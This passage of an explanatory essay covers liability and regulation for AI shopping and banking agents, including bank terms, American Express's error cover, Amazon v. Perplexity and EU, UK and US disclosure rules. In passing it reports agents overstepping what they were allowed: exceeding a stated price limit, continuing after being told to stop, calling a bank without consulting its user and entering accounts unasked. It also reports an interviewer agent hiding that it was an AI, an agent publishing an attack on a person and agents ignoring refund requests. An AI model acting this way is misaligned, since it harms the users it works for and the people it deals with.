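For Nadia's table, the transfer is smaller than it sounds, because Regulation E already made a customer responsible when someone she had given her card to did more with it than she had allowed. The banks applied the same principle to human delegates. The previous version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for everything a human delegate did, including transactions they "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this.

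A human delegate has a separate login, though, and the bank offers tools to restrict what some delegates can see or do. An agent using Nadia's password has all of her permissions, and the bank's records don't distinguish its actions from hers. She carries the same responsibility as before with less control. A separate login for agents, with its own spending limit, would restore some of that control.

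Suppose instead that the agent's provider suffers a breach and a thief uses Nadia's leaked password to take $600 from her current account. She gave her password to the provider, not to the thief, so the transfer looks unauthorised under Regulation E, but Citi's terms would treat it as authorised. Consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so the clause probably can't defeat a valid claim. It may still discourage customers who read it from making one. Business accounts and wires don't have the same federal protection, so the clause may matter more there.

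Wells Fargo now also requires customers to withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep evidence that they did so and produce it on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish article drawing on American Banker. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said customers can revoke access outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a fair reason to require notice but a weaker one to require proof, since the bank could put a "revoke" button in its own app and keep the record itself.

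Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer quoted in the same article, asks what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop and it carried on. Yue's agent did much the same with her emails. Regulation E should protect the customer from later debits if she had also told the bank, but she would probably still be liable if she had told only the agent.

### American Express's cover for agent errors

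American Express plans to take on some of this risk. It announced its cover for mistaken agent purchases on 14 April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The conditions appear in a footnote to American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026):

- The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The company behind the agent must have registered it and connected it to American Express's software.
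- The agent must have sent American Express a record of the intended purchase, confirmed by the cardholder.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
- The cardholder must first try to return the item, if a return is possible.

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable costs caused directly by the error. It would be in addition to the usual right to dispute a charge.

Nadia's claim for the $600 table looks easy if the confirmed record gives a limit of $400, because the purchase plainly differs from that record. She would have to ask the shop to take the table back, and American Express would pay if the shop refused. If she had asked for "a really nice table", she might get nothing. American Express warns that it may not pay when a request is subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

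Like AP2's signed limits, the cover would not protect against a mistake the agent made in the record itself. If the agent wrote down $700 instead of $400 and Nadia confirmed the record without checking it, the $600 purchase would fall within the recorded amount and she would get no refund.

Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider that currently offers such protection, but on its own page the company promised it "in the future". In April the technical rules for registering an agent were still under development, and the full terms had not been published. American Express also reserves the right to change the conditions. Before relying on the protection, a shopper should check that it has started and that her agent is registered.

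### A claim against the agent's provider

Nadia's agent ignored a limit she had stated clearly. US payment law doesn't settle whether its provider has to pay for the loss. According to Mondaq, general legal principles apply, and the result depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Nadia's first obstacle is likely to be the provider's terms of service. Software companies commonly offer consumer services without a warranty and cap what they will pay. If the cap were a year's fees on a $20 monthly subscription, Nadia could recover at most $240 of her $600. If the agent were free to use, a cap based on fees would leave her with nothing.

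She could try a negligence claim, arguing that a careful company would have compared the basket with her limit before paying. That standard seems reasonable, since the check costs almost nothing. However, when the parties have a contract, US courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses and apply the contract instead.

Product liability makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if no one proves the producer was careless. It usually covers injury and damage to other property, but not a disappointing purchase. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the destruction of personal data that isn't used for professional purposes, so it might help an EU user whose agent deleted family emails. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the price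 of Nadia's table.

Even a user with a good claim needs to prove what she told the agent to do. Nadia's bank statement would show the $600 but not the limit she set. The provider holds the conversation and the agent's log, while Nadia may have only what her app still displays. Mondaq advises providers to record what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and warns that a ticked box isn't enough. Users should be able to download the same record, so that the provider doesn't control the best evidence in a claim against it.

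A clear record will not resolve every dispute. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user never asked for a longer connection, because most people would assume a ticket has to be usable. She can argue strongly that the agent did the job badly, but less strongly that it did something she had prohibited.

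### EU and UK rules

If Nadia lived in the EU, she could probably send the table back. The Consumer Rights Directive lets people cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and UK regulations from 2013 do the same. A "final sale" label doesn't remove this right. She might have to pay for the return, and the right doesn't cover made-to-measure furniture or a hotel room booked for specific dates. For ordinary goods, though, it hardly matters whether she or her agent made the mistake.

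Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way she had agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the bank's record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove that she did. She usually bears at most €50 of an unauthorised payment, or £35 under the UK's version, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might well argue that giving an agent her password was grossly negligent, or that it amounted to consent.

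For purchases made with a UK credit card, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes the card company jointly liable when a seller breaks a contract or misrepresents an item priced above £100 and up to £30,000. It wouldn't cover Nadia's table, because the shop did nothing wrong, but it could help if the shop's listing had misled her agent. UK law also requires a business that sells a service to a consumer to perform it with reasonable care and skill, and the business can't exclude this duty in its terms. That would give a paying user a better claim against the agent's provider than she would probably have in the US.

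### Who could prevent the error most cheaply

There is a fair argument for leaving the loss with the user. She chose to use an agent, benefits from it and knows what she wants. Only Nadia, for example, knows whether a table would suit her dining room. If somebody else always paid, the user would have less reason to write clear instructions and could pass off a change of mind as an error.

But once she has stated a price limit, she is badly placed to prevent a purchase that breaks it. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 does. If each final prompt again costs $0.25 of her time, she would spend $250 worth of time for each such mistake she encountered. The provider's software can compare every order's price with her limit, such as $600 with $400, for a tiny fraction of a cent per order. If the provider had to pay for these errors, it would have a good reason to install the check.

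The provider is also better placed to handle assumptions that nearly all users share, such as having enough time to change planes, because it can learn from one complaint and correct the problem for everybody. Otherwise each user would have to think of it herself, but the provider should not have to guess users' private tastes.

The merchant usually can't see what the user asked for, so it can do little when an agent breaks a limit the user set. It can prevent mistakes that come from its own listing by stating the price and return terms where an agent will read them. If merchants had to pay for every error an agent made, they would probably block agents or charge all their customers more. According to Mondaq, large merchants can use contracts to make an agent's provider bear the risk of disputes over the agent's authority, but small merchants often lack the bargaining power.

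A shop may still be able to undo the mistake most cheaply. If Nadia keeps the $600 table and resells it for $300, she loses $300. If the shop takes it back, spends $80 on collection and repacking and sells it again at full price, the total loss is $80. The best result would be for the shop to accept the return and the provider to pay the $80. This wouldn't work for a hotel room if nobody noticed the mistake until after the night had passed.

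These comparisons suggest that the provider should pay when a purchase contradicts the recorded instruction or an obvious assumption behind it, and that the merchant should pay when its listing was misleading. The user should pay when the agent did what she asked and she regrets the purchase. American Express's conditions make a similar distinction between errors and disappointments, although the card company, rather than the provider, would compensate the customer.

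### Who could insure it

Suppose an agent makes an error once in 1,000 purchases, and each error costs $300 on average. A shopper who makes 50 purchases a year has about a 5% chance of losing $300 that year. A provider that handles a million purchases can expect about 1,000 errors costing $300,000 in total, and could cover them by adding $0.30 to each purchase. The provider can also see which mistakes recur, so it could often reduce the cost instead of just spreading it.

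An insurer would worry more about many errors on the same day. If a faulty update made an agent misread prices in 10,000 orders, the loss would be $3 million, ten times the provider's normal cost for a year. The provider would need savings or outside insurance to pay for that, and a small start-up might have neither. Insurers would also want data on claims, which must be scarce if few people were yet using agents to buy things, as Fortune reported in April.

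Existing business insurance may not cover these losses. General liability insurance in the US mainly covers injury, property damage and some harms such as defamation, not losses such as a customer's unwanted table. It might have covered a business whose agent published a false attack like the one on Shambaugh. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A business that lets an agent post in public should check whether its policy has one.

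## Rules on access, identification and disclosure

A shop or bank that doesn't want to argue over an agent's mistakes can try to keep the agent out. It then needs a way to recognise agents and a legal ground for refusing them. The customer may object that the agent is only doing what she could do herself.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading US case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. It can also log in to the user's account and place orders.

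Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (a line of text naming the software behind a request) that would have let Amazon identify and block the Comet Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and a similar California law. It accused the company of secretly entering customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep shoppers looking at its advertising, which agents "don't have eyeballs to see", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

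On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is being argued. It barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to destroy data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court in that case held that a website can revoke a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended Chesney's order a week later.

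On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The court had to decide who "accesses" Amazon when the Assistant shops there. Perplexity argued that its computers never entered Amazon's, because Amazon sent its pages to the user's browser and the screenshots went to Perplexity separately. It compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the site, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

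The judges agreed with Perplexity. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their opinion that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act, which carries criminal penalties, could make ordinary users criminals. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the ruling, also on the ground that users operate the tool.

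Perplexity's servers help decide what the tool does, which complicates the reasoning. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear below McCarthy's analysis, expects courts to examine how much a provider does for its users. A provider that does too much could become the responsible party, but nobody yet knows where the limit is. He also points out that clearing Perplexity leaves its users exposed to claims by Amazon.

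The ruling doesn't give agents a right to shop at Amazon. The judges decided only what "access" meant on the facts before them, and left open other claims, including negligence and similar wrongs. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon did this to Muse in September, when Muse's users began to see a popup about an unauthorised agent breaching terms the users had accepted.

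On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider the court's August decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's warning in that decision that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The case has returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that conflicts with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

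On 1 December the trial court dismissed part of the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The type of device could matter a great deal, because if the phone version reaches Amazon from Perplexity's servers instead of the user's machine, Perplexity can't say that its computers never access Amazon's.

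### Agents in bank accounts

Banks face the same problem with more money at stake. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 22 October, reported that major US banks had detected unauthorised agents operating in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had agreed to this by giving the agent her username and password, but the bank had not. Most banks require customers to log in themselves.

In other cases, an agent appeared to do something its user had not asked for. Mills told CBS News that one agent had called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. She also said the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts. The Blaze (2026) later wrote that some agents seemed to have entered accounts without permission, but Mills's reporting contains no confirmed case of this. One executive did tell her that the bank struggles to tell whether a user has authorised an agent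 or the agent has got in by itself.

All this comes from unnamed sources who gave no figures, so it shows that banks are worried but not how common either problem is. Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking agents, said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms.

The banks' concern about fraud is reasonable. A thief with Nadia's password and an agent using it with her permission can both log in correctly from an unfamiliar computer. If the bank ignores unfamiliar computers to accommodate agents, it will miss some thieves. A shared password also gives access to the whole account, so anyone who deceives the agent can try to move money as well as read the balance.

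Liability is a weaker reason for a complete ban, because banks are already trying to make customers pay for agents' mistakes through new terms. But a bank may still have to refund thefts that follow a leak at an agent's provider.

The case for giving agents access is that customers want help with their own money and can already hire a person to provide it. David Sacks, a technology investor whom CBS News calls the White House AI czar, wrote that most of the activity Mills described was customers sharing logins and was "in no way" a cyberattack. He wants banks to support agents that customers direct, starting with read-only access. Nadia's agent could then tell her she spends too much on restaurants but could not pay a bill. Sacks regards full access with the user's own login as a separate risk that needs more care. His model is American Express's connection to Muse, which lets users grant,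 limit and revoke access.

A password can't be made read-only, so this proposal requires the bank to issue a separate credential that it can restrict and cancel. Banks already do this for budgeting apps such as Quicken, and Mills reports that most banks have allowed read-only access for agents or are moving towards it. Blocking agents without offering such a credential may favour agents that are better at passing for a person. Read-only access prevents transfers, but the agent's provider still sees every transaction.

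The EU's second Payment Services Directive has offered a compromise since 2018. With a customer's consent, a licensed company can read her payment account or start a payment from it. The company must identify itself to the bank each time. The bank can refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, so it can't turn a company away merely for being a competitor. An agent's provider would need a licence to rely on these rules, which is expensive for a start-up.

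### Security reasons and commercial reasons

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon told reporters that Meta had not warned it about Muse, and that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see the passwords it uses. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages.

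The complaint about personalisation has little to do with safety. A shopper may be glad to avoid suggestions designed to sell her more. In its competition argument to the Ninth Circuit, Perplexity claimed that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The Blaze reports that Amazon directs shoppers to its own Alexa-based assistant. Citi similarly warns about outside agents but not about its own AI tools.

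A company can reasonably trust its own agent more than outside agents, because it can inspect its own. But Amazon could deal with the security problems by publishing conditions that any agent could meet, such as identifying itself, never storing passwords and naming a contact for complaints. It would then be harder for Amazon to justify excluding a rival that complied. US law generally doesn't require such conditions, because a business can usually choose whom to deal with and competition law makes only narrow exceptions. Shoppers can still go elsewhere, though leaving a gift shop is easier than leaving the bank that holds their mortgage.

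### What an agent's identifier would reveal

No general US rule requires an AI agent to identify itself or its principal to a seller. Agency law also lets a human agent buy something without saying that she is acting for somebody else, but the seller can then hold her to the contract. An AI agent can't be held to a contract, so a seller who sues has to find the person behind it.

A user-agent string is a poor identifier because any software can copy it. Proposed alternatives use digital signatures. In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the agent's provider signs each request, and the website checks the signature against a key that the provider has published. This proves which company sent the agent but not that a user asked it to buy anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes that the agent also carry a signed statement of who delegated the task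 and what the agent may do.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running copy of a system, such as a single conversation. People dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up safety certificates, past incidents or whom to contact about a malfunction. A model's name is not enough to identify an agent because many copies of the same model are running, as Anthropic found when people blamed it for the email to Rob Pike.

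The table compares what a shop would learn from four forms of identification and what Nadia would give up.

| What the agent presents | What the shop learns | Privacy cost to Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that it is an AI | That software is writing | Very small |
| The provider's signature | Which company to complain to | Small, unless the provider has few users |
| A code that stays the same at one shop | That the same customer has returned | The shop can build a history of her visits |
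| Her verified name | Whom to sue | Shops can combine their records of her |

A signature from the agent's provider is enough for most purchases, since the shop gets paid and knows whom to contact if the agent misbehaves. A shop has reason to ask for the customer's name when the sale creates a debt or the law requires it, as with a bank account. If an agent asks twenty shops about returns, none of them needs to know who the customer is. If the agent used a different code at each shop, the shops would find it harder to link their records of the customer.

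A compulsory register of agents could connect each agent's code to a verified person and release the name only to a court or regulator. But the register would record who uses which agent, and both thieves and governments would find that information useful. It would also miss the people it most needs to include, because companies such as Meta would register while fraudsters would pass their agents off as people. Banks already struggle to tell agents from people.

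Honest providers also need a reason to identify their agents. Perplexity had a good commercial reason not to, because Amazon would have used the identifying string to block the Assistant. The EU's payment rules avoid this problem by giving companies that identify themselves a right of access that others don't have. A shop could do something similar by letting signed agents browse and buy while slowing down unsigned ones.

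### Laws and guidance for deployers

The table separates binding law from guidance.

| Measure | Status | Who it covers | What it asks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Law | Providers of AI systems meant to deal directly with people | Make sure people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Applies from 2 August 2026 |
| California's bot-disclosure law | Law | Anyone using a bot online with people in California | Don't hide that it is a bot to deceive people over a sale or a vote | In force since 1 July 2019 |
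| California's law on AI-only dismissals | Law | Employers | Don't leave a dismissal to AI alone | September 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | Organisations that deploy agents | Limit agents' powers and keep people accountable | January 2026 |
| UK competition authority's advice on agents | Guidance on existing law | Businesses whose agents deal with consumers | Make agents follow consumer law | March 2026 |
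| US standards institute's agent initiative | Voluntary standards work | Nobody is bound | Develop standards for agent security and identity | Began in February 2026 |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people are told they are dealing with an AI. People must get this information clearly and no later than their first interaction. A company that breaches the article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

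The amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 kept the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. They gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. They also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include those used to hire and dismiss staff, to 2 December 2027.

California's bot law is much narrower. It applies only if someone intends to mislead a person about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and so encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. A clear disclosure is a complete defence. Nadia's agent would not break this law by asking a shop about its returns policy without saying it was an AI.

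The newer California law covers who decides to dismiss a worker. How much such a law protects workers depends on what it counts as a human decision. For example, staff at Andon Labs prompted Luna to consider dismissing the employee who had been late, then reviewed its decision and carried it out. A rule that required only a person's signature would have allowed this, but one that required an independent review would not.

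Singapore's framework comes closest to a manual for deployers. It advises them to limit an agent's access to tools and data, decide in advance which actions need human approval, and test and monitor the agent. It also recommends giving each agent an identity traceable to a responsible person or organisation. Ignoring this advice is not itself illegal, but a customer suing for negligence might cite the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

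The UK's Competition and Markets Authority advises that a business is responsible for what its agent tells customers, as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. This advice is backed by statute, and the authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. A shop whose agent ignored valid refund requests, as agents did in Andon Labs' simulations, could therefore be penalised under existing law.

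The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they can access. Its standards are voluntary, but other bodies could require them. For example, a bank could admit only agents that meet them.

### An interviewer who does not say it is an AI

Luna interviewed some applicants for jobs at Andon Market without telling them it was an AI. California's bot law probably didn't require it to. The law concerns sales and elections, and a job interview doesn't clearly involve either. The law also applies only if a person intends to mislead, and Luna seems to have decided by itself not to tell applicants. A court might find that intent in an employer who knew about the practice and let it continue.

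From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses to notify job applicants before using automated technology in place of human judgement to make hiring decisions. The regulations apply mainly to businesses that have annual revenue above about $26 million or hold personal data on a very large number of people, so a large retailer with an AI interviewer would have to give notice, but a single gift shop probably would not.

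In the EU, from August 2026, the provider of an interviewer like Luna would have to design it to tell applicants that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. Andon Labs could hardly argue that it was obvious if an applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face. From December 2027, an employer will also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide on them, and assign competent people to oversee it, but neither rule entitles an applicant to a human interviewer.

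### A stranger looking for an agent's operator

Scott Shambaugh knew that an AI agent had attacked him, so he would have learned nothing new from a label identifying it as AI. He needed to reach its operator, and most of these rules would not have helped him do that, even if they had applied where he lived.

The EU AI Act's duties on deployers don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and the operator could well be one of them. California's bot law doesn't apply because the post wasn't selling anything. The CAN-SPAM Act, a US law, requires commercial emails to include a valid postal address and a way to opt out. It covers the 500 sales emails in the earlier example, but not a blog post or an unpaid offer of code.

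GitHub's own terms come closer, because they allow automated accounts but require a human to set each one up, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does. GitHub therefore has an email address, but Shambaugh couldn't see it, and it might not have led to a name. He could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to disclose what it knew, but that is slow and expensive, and he only wanted someone to switch the agent off.

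A law requiring everyone who lets an agent post in public to publish their name would probably face a constitutional challenge in the US, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. A law that only required platforms to forward complaints to operators, and to suspend agents whose operators didn't reply, would be a much smaller burden. With a two-day deadline for replies, it could have stopped Rathbun several days sooner.
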